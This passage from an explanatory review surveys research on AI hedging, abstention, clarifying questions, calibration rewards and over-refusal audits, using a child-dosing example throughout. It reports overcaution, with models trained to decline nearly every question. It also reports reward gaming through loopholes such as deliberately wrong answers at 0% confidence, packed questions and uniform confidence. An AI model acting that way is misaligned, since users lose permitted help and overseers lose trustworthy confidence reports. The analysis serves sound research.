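| Replies followed by a request based on taste | 19% | 11% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only 17% of those who got questions found answering them extra effort. They also spent about 46 seconds less per decision on reading and evaluating the reply, but that doesn't count the time they took to answer the questions, and some of the saving came from checking less. Zheng and colleagues paid the participants to finish, so the experiment can't show how many ordinary users would abandon a conversation.

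Participants most often missed errors close to what the assistant had asked about. For example, it might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, follow their choice, and then recommend a lock that would arrive after the deadline. They accepted 60% of such replies unchanged, compared with 43% when the error concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about. The questions may have made people feel that the matter was settled, or the tailored replies may have looked more carefully prepared, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

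A carer who has just said that he is about to give the medicine might likewise assume that the assistant has checked the dose for a child. If the shifts in the table applied to him, asking would make him 15 points more likely to accept a right dose and 13 points more likely to accept a wrong one. With L = 49, that helps him only if the assistant is at least 98% sure of the dose. If the assistant is 90% sure and gives the dose after asking, he is worse off by about 0.5 on average than if it had given the same dose without asking. But the questions behind those shifts were about taste, and a question about stakes might make people more careful.

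### Whether hedges improve decisions

An experiment in September 2023 tested how an assistant's expressions of doubt affect its users. The 404 participants, all in the United States, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI. Another saw plain AI answers, half of them wrong. The other two groups saw the same answers, but half began with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonally for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems"). The researchers added these expressions at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

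People without AI got 74% of the questions right, and those given unhedged AI answers got 64%. Accuracy was 73% when the AI expressed doubt in the first person. With impersonal hedges it was 68%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from the result for unhedged answers. First-person doubts helped by making people check. Participants who saw them said they relied on the AI for 57% of the hedged answers, compared with 73% of the other answers, and reported more web searches.

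The group without AI shows what happens when an assistant declines, so the results can replace the made-up payoffs for a hedge. In the first-person group, when the AI was right, 92% of participants answered correctly without a hedge and 89% with one, compared with 78% of people who had no AI. When the AI was wrong, 56% answered wrongly without a hedge and 48% with one, compared with 35% without AI. The hedge therefore kept about 79% of the AI's benefit and 60% of its harm. The assumed 80% for benefit was close, but the assumed 25% for harm was far too low. At L = 9, an assistant should therefore hedge only when its confidence is between about 0.87 and 0.94, instead of between 0.74 and 0.97. These shares are rough because they rest on small differences between imprecise estimates. The impersonal wording kept only about 31% of the benefit and 52% of the harm, so by the same calculation it would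 never be the best choice.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people judged how likely a model's answers were to be right, using only the model's explanations. Those who read ordinary explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.59), while the models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

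Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") happened to match the model's confidence. Readers were better at judging whether the model was right in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A carer with the label in front of him is better placed, because he can use it to replace a doubtful answer with a good one.

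### Putting the doubt in the right place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared well-placed and badly placed doubts. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place. In most versions, participants couldn't see the board, so they had to judge from the AI's message whether it had chosen the right piece. The AI had chosen correctly only about 36% of the time.

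| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with doubts on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with doubts where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The doubts in the third row worked well, but the researchers had placed them by looking up which moves were wrong. In the fourth row they used the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors on these moves no better than chance. Participants noticed the doubts in both versions and thought the AI sounded about equally unsure. They had no way of knowing that the doubts in the fourth row were much less informative.

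Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly placed doubts can do more harm than good. Whether they do depends on how much the user loses from an error. Compared with the description alone, the model's own doubts led people to reject about seven more right moves in every 100 and prevented about four wrong ones. That leaves a user with L = 1 worse off and a user with L above about 1.5 better off, although at 36% accuracy a user with much to lose should reject every move. In the results that Yona and colleagues reviewed, models judge factual answers better than these puzzle moves, so hedges on factual answers should do better than those in the fourth row.

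### The same words mean different things to different readers

Even a well-placed doubt can fail because readers interpret it differently. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after each of many introductory phrases. The results in *Relying on the Unreliable* include these:

| Phrase before the answer | Readers who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
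| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Many more readers relied on "pretty certain" than on "pretty sure", though a writer might use the two interchangeably. People relied on "I would answer" as often as on "fairly sure", even though it expresses no particular confidence. The percentages behind these comparisons are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 readers per phrase, so small gaps may be due to chance.

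Differences in how readers interpret a hedge do the most damage to people whose threshold lies within the range of interpretations. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure and says "likely", which one reader takes to mean 65% and another 90%. If both have L = 3, their threshold is 0.75, so the second reader uses the answer and the first ignores it, even though using it would be worth 0.2 on average. The difference in interpretation doesn't affect the student, who would use the answer either way, or the carer, who would ignore it either way.

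A developer could choose hedging phrases by testing them on readers. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers had a language model write 50 versions of each answer at five levels of confidence, including outright refusal, for people to annotate. Such data show how the average reader interprets a phrase, but an assistant that relies on the average will still mislead readers who interpret the phrase very differently.

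Numbers avoid some of this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people for *When Should I Trust This?*, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". But they disagreed about what a percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. "There is an 80% chance that this dose is right" is therefore less likely to be misread than "Confidence: 80%".

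Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who each saw one chatbot reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The reply came with a percentage, a label, sources, sources together with a verbal cue, or nothing extra. These additions slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the reply was correct. The experiment didn't measure people's decisions, so it can't show which format would best protect the carer.

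### Doubts on everything

Hedging nearly every answer is uninformative. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and hedges 91% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong ones. Its hedged answers are still right 79% of the time, so a reader has little reason to heed the hedges. If she ignores them, she will also ignore the rare one that matters, because it looks like the others. None of the experiments here followed the same readers for weeks, so they can't show how quickly people start ignoring hedges.

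*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared more and less detailed ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. The study gave 192 graduates eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, one saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each step of the argument, and one saw the uncertain words shaded red.

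None of the three displays made people's answers reliably more accurate. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With scores for each step, people opened a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The single score had neither effect, but it made people slightly less confident in their own answers.

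This is weak evidence against expressing doubts in detail in general, because the displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the scores, and many of the scores were probably too confident. But it does show that people sometimes check an assistant's answers less when it gives more information about its uncertainty.

### Specific reasons for doubt

A reader who is told "I am unsure of the year, not the name" knows what to look up. None of these experiments tested such a sentence, but the puzzle study comes close. When the AI described the chosen piece exactly, participants accepted 57% of wrong moves instead of 78%, and accepted right ones as often as before, although the AI expressed no doubt. They knew which piece the instructions called for, so they could see when the description didn't fit.

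Explaining why the AI is unsure may have less effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or neither. The groups were about equally confident in their decisions, at 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, and reported relying on the AI to a similar degree.

A hedge probably helps readers more when they can compare its details with something they know. For example, a carer who reads "This is the total for a whole day, for a child of 20 kilograms" can notice that he needs a single dose or that his child weighs less. If he reads "My sources disagree about the maximum", he has nothing to compare it with unless the assistant also tells him to read the label.

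### Why people may reward confident answers

In the medical experiment, first-person doubts raised accuracy by nine percentage points, more than impersonal doubts did, but lowered people's willingness to trust and use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. With impersonal doubts, the score was 3.36. A company that chose between the two by user ratings would pick the less helpful one.

The same preference can affect training, because developers commonly train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes models overconfident because raters mark down expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people's tendency to prefer longer, more detailed explanations could also be a cause. Another possibility they raise is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

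People sometimes respond better to a hedged answer than to a confident one. When 156 people played the word game Codenames with advice from a language model, moderately uncertain advice led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than very confident or very uncertain advice. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that an expression of doubt would make a wrong answer easier to forgive, while a confident error might make them stop using the system. But people who rate an answer right after reading it usually don't know whether it is wrong, so they notice that the hedge is less pleasant to read without learning what mistake it might have prevented.

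### Users who know their stakes and users who don't

A user who knows what an error would do mainly needs to learn p. The findings on wording and on how readers judge answers matter most to her, because she can apply her own threshold only if she understands the hedge. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that for his own health he would want 100%, not just "high confidence". In their survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for games and entertainment.

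People may not act on information they want. Only 39% of the people surveyed gave high stakes as a reason for double-checking an AI's answers. In the experiment, people were sceptical of medical replies whatever indicator came with them. That reaction to the subject would make a medical student as wary as a patient, and wouldn't help either tell a reliable answer from a doubtful one. None of the experiments on hedges gave some readers more to lose than others from the same answer, so they don't show how well people match their caution to their stakes.

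Results on what people do by default, such as how often they accept flawed replies or open a link, are more relevant to a user who doesn't know the stakes. Suppose a carer thinks giving a child the wrong dose would be a minor problem, with L = 3, so his threshold for giving the drug is 0.75. He can read "80%" exactly as the assistant meant it, decide sensibly given what he believes and give the drug, but lose 9 on average because L is really 49. Better calibration or clearer wording won't protect him unless the assistant also tells him what a wrong dose could do to the child.

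## Training each policy

Prompts alone often fail to make a model account for the harm of an error, so researchers have tried training it to. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to many questions, a program scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The program usually gives points only for right answers, which rewards guessing. Each of the four policies needs a different scoring rule, and some also need different training data.

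### A fixed tolerance

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) makes the simplest change, called Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, which is the same as the error cost L. The threshold is therefore λ/(1 + λ). The developer sets this threshold by choosing λ before training, and has to train another model to change it.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and medical multiple-choice questions. Each model gave eight responses to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the average. The table shows results on 2,538 mathematics problems, which the researchers also used to choose which version of each model to report.

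| λ | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lost less than one right answer per 100 questions. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 was much less efficient, because the model gave up almost eight right answers for each error it avoided. That is still worthwhile for a user with L = 10, but not for one with L = 5.

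The medical model was less accurate, getting 50% of the questions right when errors carried no penalty. At λ = 1 it answered 54% of the questions and got 59% of those right. At λ = 5 it answered 7% and got 87% of those right. At λ = 10 it declined 99.6% of the questions. This was close to the best it could do, because answering required 91% confidence and none of the medical models was that accurate even on the questions it answered.

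A high penalty is risky early in training, when the model still makes many mistakes. Suppose it gets 40% of its answers right and λ is 10. Answering then scores 0.4 − 10 × 0.6 = −5.6 on average, so training pushes the model to decline. If it declines in all eight responses to a question, they all score 0, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that question. It may then keep declining questions it could have learned to solve.

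In the logic puzzles, the model with λ = 20 ended up declining everything. About a quarter of the way through training, the model with λ = 10 was declining 97% of the easy puzzles. This later fell to 10%, but it went on declining more than 95% of the hard ones. A separate penalty of λ/2 for unfinished or badly formatted responses may also have encouraged declining. At the start of training, the model ran out of space on about 90% of the hard puzzles, and it could avoid this penalty with a short response like "I don't know".

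For mathematics and medicine, Mohamadi and colleagues first trained the models briefly without a penalty for wrong answers, mainly to teach them the format. This raised accuracy on the medical questions from 33% to 48% before the penalty began. A developer could also start with a low λ and raise it as the model improves.

### A threshold in the prompt

An assistant that infers the stakes, or asks about them, must apply a different threshold to each user. One way to train it to do so is to state a threshold in every training prompt and score the response using that threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for declining, where τ is the threshold. These are the Reinforced Hesitation scores divided by 1 + λ, which leaves the best decision unchanged and keeps every penalty below 1.

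The experiment used Qwen3-14B and trivia questions, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in training and 0.65 and 0.85 in the test. The researchers compared the trained model with two methods that do not retrain the answering model. The first, a calibrated filter, asks the untrained model whether its answer is true, adjusts the probability using 500 other questions, and shows the answer only if the adjusted probability is above the threshold. The second trains a separate copy of the model on 8,000 graded examples to judge answers, then filters answers by that copy's calibrated judgement.

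| Method | Average score | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Trained, scored by the threshold in the prompt | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Trained, always scored as if the threshold were 0.75 | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Calibrated filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Separately trained judge | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |
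| Declining everything | 0 | 0% | – |

Training worked much better than the prompt alone, but the simple filter did even better on average. The threshold also had little effect on the trained model. When it rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions the model answered fell by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for the model whose training score ignored the threshold. With the separately trained judge, the share fell by about 20 points. Results varied so much between repeated training runs that the difference between the two trained models may be due to chance.

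Earlier attempts had the same problem. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that their model declined about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. When Mohamadi and colleagues stated a λ between 0 and 10 in the prompt, the rate of declining changed by only 8 points, compared with 34 points between separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the penalties in the prompts, did slightly better than the model given each penalty, which had mostly learned to act on the average.

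*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to a step in the training algorithm that Wu, Liu and colleagues used. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Suppose four of the eight responses in a group are wrong and the other four decline, which scores 0. The wrong answers score −1 if L = 1 and −9 if L = 9, so the average is −0.5 or −4.5. After the division, wrong answers get −1 and declining gets +1 in both cases, so the model can't learn that an error is worse when L = 9. He, He and colleagues found that most groups contained only one or two different scores, and the division removes the size of the penalty from all of these.

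He and colleagues left out the division, but then questions with high thresholds can dominate training, because an error loses 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 points at 0.99. So they multiplied all scores at threshold t by (1 − t)^b. This doesn't change the best decision, because it shrinks gains and losses by the same factor. With b = 0 the penalties keep their full size, and with b = 1 the scores become 1 − t and −t, as in the trivia experiment. He and colleagues raised b from 0 to 1 during training, so that training began with the strongest penalties.

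When they kept b at 1 throughout, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds. That may help explain the trivia result, although the trivia models also trained on only 504 questions, versus 30,000 examples here. Leaving out the division isn't enough by itself, since the algorithm Mohamadi and colleagues used also omits it.

With the full method, a model with 4 billion parameters declined about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. It had learned to use the threshold, but was still less accurate at 0.9 than the prompt required. Obscure facts remained difficult even for the larger model, with 30 billion parameters. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, it fell short of the requested accuracy by 37 points on average and would have scored better by declining every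 question. Because He and colleagues trained with thresholds up to 0.90 and tested up to 0.95, the results don't show how the models would behave at the carer's threshold of 0.98.

### Cues instead of numbers

Nobody appears to have trained a model to adjust how readily it declines based on contextual cues about the stakes. The training data would have a remark such as "I have the bottle here" instead of the stated threshold. The scoring program would still need an error penalty that the model doesn't see, such as 29.8, the average for people who mention the bottle.

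The same factual question would also have to appear with different cues. If every drug question in the data came from a carer, the model could learn to decline all drug questions. Some prompts should contain irrelevant remarks, as in the matched test, so that the model doesn't become cautious whenever a message is longer or more personal.

Models that tend to act on the average penalty when the prompt states a number may be even more likely to do so when they have to infer the penalty from a remark. A developer could reduce this risk by having one model estimate a threshold from the message and another, trained on numerical thresholds, decide whether to answer. The developer could then inspect the estimate and set a minimum threshold for a dosing tool.

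### A reward for stated confidence

To let users decide for themselves, a model has to state a confidence that they can rely on. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

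c − (q − c)².

An answer given with 80% confidence therefore earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. When the stated confidence is q and the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If it measured only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that some earlier training methods allow this. Under RLCR, that answer earns 0, while an honest answer with 50% confidence earns 0.25 on average. If the common logarithmic penalty replaced the squared error, the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher, because the honest answer would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

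In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right, measured within ten bands of confidence.

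| Training | Right, same kind of question | Calibration error | Right, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model nearly calibrated on the kind of question it was trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other tests, it halved the calibration error compared with ordinary training but left an error of 21 percentage points, which is too large for the carer. The model was also sometimes highly confident in contradictory answers to the same question.

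Most of the improvement came from the reward. The model trained only for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37, and telling it to reason about its uncertainty lowered that only to 0.34.

### One reward for every tolerance

RLCR does not mention an error cost, but its reward equals twice the threshold score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Suppose the model states confidence q, and a program shows the answer only to users whose threshold t is at most q. A right answer scores 1 − t for each of these users and 0 for everyone else. The average over all thresholds is the integral of 1 − t from 0 to q, which is q − q²/2. Doubling this gives 2q − q², which equals 1 − (1 − q)², the RLCR reward for a right answer.

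A wrong answer scores −t for each user who sees it. The integral of −t from 0 to q is −q²/2, and doubling this gives −q², the RLCR reward for a wrong answer. At q = 0.8, the averages for a right and a wrong answer are 0.48 and −0.32, and doubling them gives the 0.96 and −0.64 calculated above.

Wu, Liu and colleagues derived their reward by averaging over users with different tolerances. RLCR therefore trains for every tolerance at once, but it gives too little weight to users who lose a lot from an error. Only 2% of the range of possible thresholds lies above the carer's, which is 0.98. The threshold score also divides each user's gains and losses by 1 + L, so a carer's loss of 49 from an error counts as only 0.98.

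As a result, the reward hardly penalises the overconfidence that is most dangerous for a carer. If a model is right 90% of the time but states 99% confidence, its average reward falls by only (0.99 − 0.90)² = 0.0081, while a carer who acts on the stated confidence loses 4 on average.

A developer can correct this by giving some thresholds more weight. Wu, Liu and colleagues gave the most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which turns the squared error into a logarithmic penalty. They cut off the extremes, which keeps the penalty finite and avoids the problem with deliberately wrong answers. The squared error penalises stating 59% when the correct figure is 50% as much as stating 99% when it is 90%, while the logarithmic version penalises the second error almost nine times as much as the first. In tests on competition mathematics, the logarithmic version raised the ratio of right to wrong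 answers further than the squared error did, but on one set of problems its calibration error was 0.075, compared with 0.032 for the squared error. The two versions also used different training algorithms, so the reward may not explain all of the difference.

Every threshold needs some weight, not just the student's 0.5 and the carer's 0.98. If only these counted, the model would get the same reward for stating 60% or 90%, so training wouldn't teach it to state accurate probabilities between those thresholds.

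For longer answers, Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a model to give its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution, although the training data gave only the final answer. They combined the steps into one figure by multiplying the confidences or taking the lowest. Multiplying can mask overconfidence in individual steps, since ten steps at 80% give a reasonable-looking 11% for the whole solution. When the lowest is used, the overall figure can be low only if the model gives at least one step a low confidence. This version distinguished right steps from wrong ones better.

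Experiments have given mixed results on whether training confidence works better than training the decision to decline. In the mathematics test, Mohamadi and colleagues applied the matching threshold to a model trained with RLCR. It did as well as Reinforced Hesitation at L = 0, but at L = 10 it got 43% of the questions right, compared with 63% for Reinforced Hesitation, with almost the same number of errors. In experiments by He and colleagues, RLCR had the better average score with the smaller model but the worse one with the larger model.

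One weakness of RLCR is that models may use only a few confidence levels. The model that He and colleagues tested stated only round figures, such as 0.8 or 0.9, even though the prompt allowed more decimals. With such a model, the carer can't distinguish a confidence of 0.96 from one of 0.99.

### Training a model to ask

A model can't learn to ask from a fixed list of questions and answers, because someone has to answer its questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, used simulated users. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into a short request for an image. A second model, which had the full description, played the user and answered the assistant's questions without volunteering anything else. The assistant then wrote its own description,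 and its reward was the share of the hidden details it recovered.

The assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail. Some simulated users answered every question, while others lost patience after a random number of questions. Training with patient users raised the share of details that Qwen3-8B recovered from 28% to 78%. When the model couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% with or without the training, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient.

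In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant produced images closer to the target than the untrained one did. Participants answered 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9, and took 440 seconds instead of 534. But the trained assistant's questions were 21 words longer on average and the replies to them 17 words longer, so the drop in the number of questions overstates how much effort participants saved.

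An earlier method by Zhang and colleagues scores a clarifying question by how well the assistant can help once the user has replied. It simulates several users who mean different things by the same request, has each of them reply to the question, and trains the assistant to prefer the question that helps most across these users. The method could be adapted to stakes by simulating a student and a carer who ask the same question about a medicine. Asking "Are you about to give the medicine?" would score well because the assistant could then answer the student and refer the carer to the label. No published experiment appears to have trained an assistant with this adaptation. The details hidden by Pranav M R and colleagues change what the user wants, not how much harm an error would do.

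Their reward also has no penalty for asking questions, only a limit on the number, so the assistant learned what to ask but not when to stop. When it could decide when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. A developer could teach it when to stop by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each question, but the penalty has to be about right. In the painkiller example, if the assistant's confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best policy changes with the penalty as follows.

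| Price of a question, in right answers | Ask when confidence is between | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.53 and 0.97 | 44% |
| 0.30 | 0.67 and 0.92 | 25% |
| 0.64 or more | never | 0% |

If there is no penalty for asking, a useless question doesn't lower the model's reward, so training doesn't discourage the model from asking every time. If the penalty is too high, the model stops asking, and training then has no useful questions to reward. The model can get stuck never asking, just as a model can get stuck always declining.

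The deduction for asking a question also has to match the scale of each user's scores. If a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one −t, a right answer for a carer earns only 0.02. A flat deduction of 0.05 would outweigh two of the carer's right answers, but it is only a tenth of the 0.5 that a student's right answer earns.

### Data, graders and loopholes

The methods differ in what the developer has to collect and in how a model can score well without doing what the developer wanted.

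| Policy | Training data | What the grader must know | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance | Questions with known answers | The right answer | Declining everything when the penalty is high |
| Inferring the stakes | The same questions with different cues | The right answer and the error cost for each message | Reacting to the subject or tone instead of the stakes |
| Asking | Simulated users with hidden plans | The right answer, the user's stakes and the price of a question | Packing several questions into one |
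| Stating uncertainty | Questions with known answers | The right answer | Giving every answer the same average confidence |

The last loophole earns only part of the reward. A model that is right on half the questions and always states 50% confidence averages 0.25, but it would average 0.5 if it could tell exactly which answers were right. Training a model to ask questions has a further weakness, because the simulated users reply truthfully and a real carer who wants an answer may not.

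All four methods depend on a grader that recognises right answers, and automatic graders often reject correct ones because of their wording. When the researchers behind the trivia experiment had 150 responses reviewed by hand, 40 that the grader had marked as errors turned out to be right. (They had chosen a varied sample, so this doesn't show how often the grader was wrong overall.)

Grading mistakes matter most when the stakes are high. If a grader rejects 3% of right answers, even an answer that is certain to be right earns credit only 97% of the time. That is below the carer's threshold of 0.98, so training would reward the model for declining every question.

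### Guarantees from held-out data

None of these training methods guarantees an error rate on new questions. A developer can add a guarantee after training, using any score that ranks the model's answers by how reliable they seem. She needs graded answers to questions the model hasn't trained on. For each possible cut-off score, she counts the errors among the answers above it and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, which allows for bad luck in the sample. She picks the lowest cut-off whose bound is within her limit, so that the assistant answers as many questions as possible. If no cut-off qualifies, the assistant has to decline every question.

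If future questions come from the same source as the sample, the error rate among the answers will stay within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. At that probability, and for a single cut-off chosen in advance, the developer needs 59 graded answers without an error to support a limit of 5%, and 149 to support a limit of 2%. If the sample contains one error, the 2% limit requires 236 answers.

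The guarantee covers the average answer, so errors can still cluster in the questions that carers ask. It also fails when the questions change. At a threshold of 0.65, the calibrated filter in the trivia experiment got 77% of its answers right on questions like those used to calibrate it, but only 37% on questions from another source, NQ-Open. To protect the carer, the developer therefore has to collect questions about children's doses and grade the answers.

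## Checking for over-refusal

An assistant that has learned to decline may decline too often. An auditor can't tell this from the share of questions it declines alone, because an assistant that declines half of them may know very little or may be withholding answers that would have helped. The auditor also has to check how many of its answers were right, how many were wrong, and how it would have answered the questions it declined.

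### Two models and 1,000 questions

Suppose model A answers 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 720 right, while model B answers 500 and gets 475 right. If a right answer scores 1, an error scores −L and declining scores 0, A scores 720 − 180L and B scores 475 − 25L. The scores are equal at L = 245/155, or about 1.6. A is better for users who lose less than that from an error, such as the student, and B is better for users who lose more.

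A gives 400 more answers than B, and 245 (61%) of the extra answers are right. The models tie at an error cost of 1.6 because that cost corresponds to a threshold of 0.61.

If each decline costs the user C, A loses another 100C and B another 500C. A is then better when

L < (245 + 400C)/155.

| Loss from each decline, C | A is better when L is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.2 |
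| 2 | 6.7 |

Anyone who calls B too cautious has therefore assumed something about both L and C.

The totals don't show which of B's declines were mistakes. To find out, the auditor can make B guess on the 500 questions it declined, as Zong and colleagues did with their models. Suppose 300 of the guesses are right, and sorting all 500 by B's confidence gives one group of 250 that is 90% right and another that is 30% right. With C at zero, a student would gain 0.8 per question on average from answers to the first group and lose 0.4 from answers to the second. B therefore over-refuses on the first 250 questions for students, but all 500 declines were correct for carers, whose threshold is 0.98.

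A common measure does not capture this distinction. Wen and colleagues list an "over-conservativeness score", the share of questions the model should answer but declines. If all 1,000 questions have known answers and the auditor counts every decline as a fault, B scores 50% regardless of who is asking or how little B knew about the questions it declined.

### Curves of error against coverage

A and B might differ in what they know or only in how readily they answer. To find out which, an auditor can rank A's answers by confidence and calculate the error rate among the most confident ones at each level of coverage.

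Suppose A's 500 most confident answers contain 15 errors. A's error rate at B's coverage would then be 3%, compared with B's 5%, so a developer could make A the better model for cautious users by raising its threshold. If those 500 answers contain 50 errors, no threshold on this measure of confidence would let A match B's error rate at that coverage.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. Wen and colleagues also describe measuring the largest coverage at which the answers still reach a chosen accuracy, which suits an operator with a fixed error limit.

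The curve depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence. A model that assigns 0.99 to every right answer and 0.985 to every wrong one has the best possible curve for its accuracy, but a carer who trusted those figures would act on every wrong answer. The curve also treats all errors alike. Lei and colleagues proved that if a harmful error and a mild one swap places in the ranking, the area under the curve stays the same, although the benefit to users changes.

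### Averaging over many thresholds

In April 2026, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, proposed the Behavioral Alignment Score, which takes the size of the stated confidence into account. For a user with threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), which is that user's L, and declining earns 0. If the model states confidence s, only users whose threshold is at most s get the answer. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

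- s for a right answer, and
- s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

Under the Behavioral Alignment Score, a right answer at 80% confidence scores 0.8 and a wrong one −0.81. At 99%, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −3.62. A model gets the best average score by stating its true confidence. RLCR, the training reward described earlier, also averages over thresholds, but it shrinks the losses of users with a lot at stake, which the Behavioral Alignment Score counts in full.

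Two models can have nearly the same average score but suit very different users. If model A is 80% confident in each of its answers, model B is 95% confident in each of its own, and a decline counts as zero confidence, A scores 0.43 and B scores 0.40. As with RLCR, a developer can give some thresholds more weight.

The score also penalizes excessive doubt only lightly. For answers that are right 90% of the time, stating 99% confidence lowers the average score by 0.14, while stating 81% lowers it by only 0.03. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues defend this by arguing that being too cautious is often safer than being confidently wrong. That is reasonable for the carer, but it makes the score a poor way to detect over-refusal.

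All 12 models tested scored above zero on MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice medical questions, and below zero on SimpleQA, where declining every question would have scored higher. On SimpleQA, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's medium-sized model had nearly the same calibration error (68% and 69%) and area under the error curve (0.75 and 0.74). But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with almost complete confidence.

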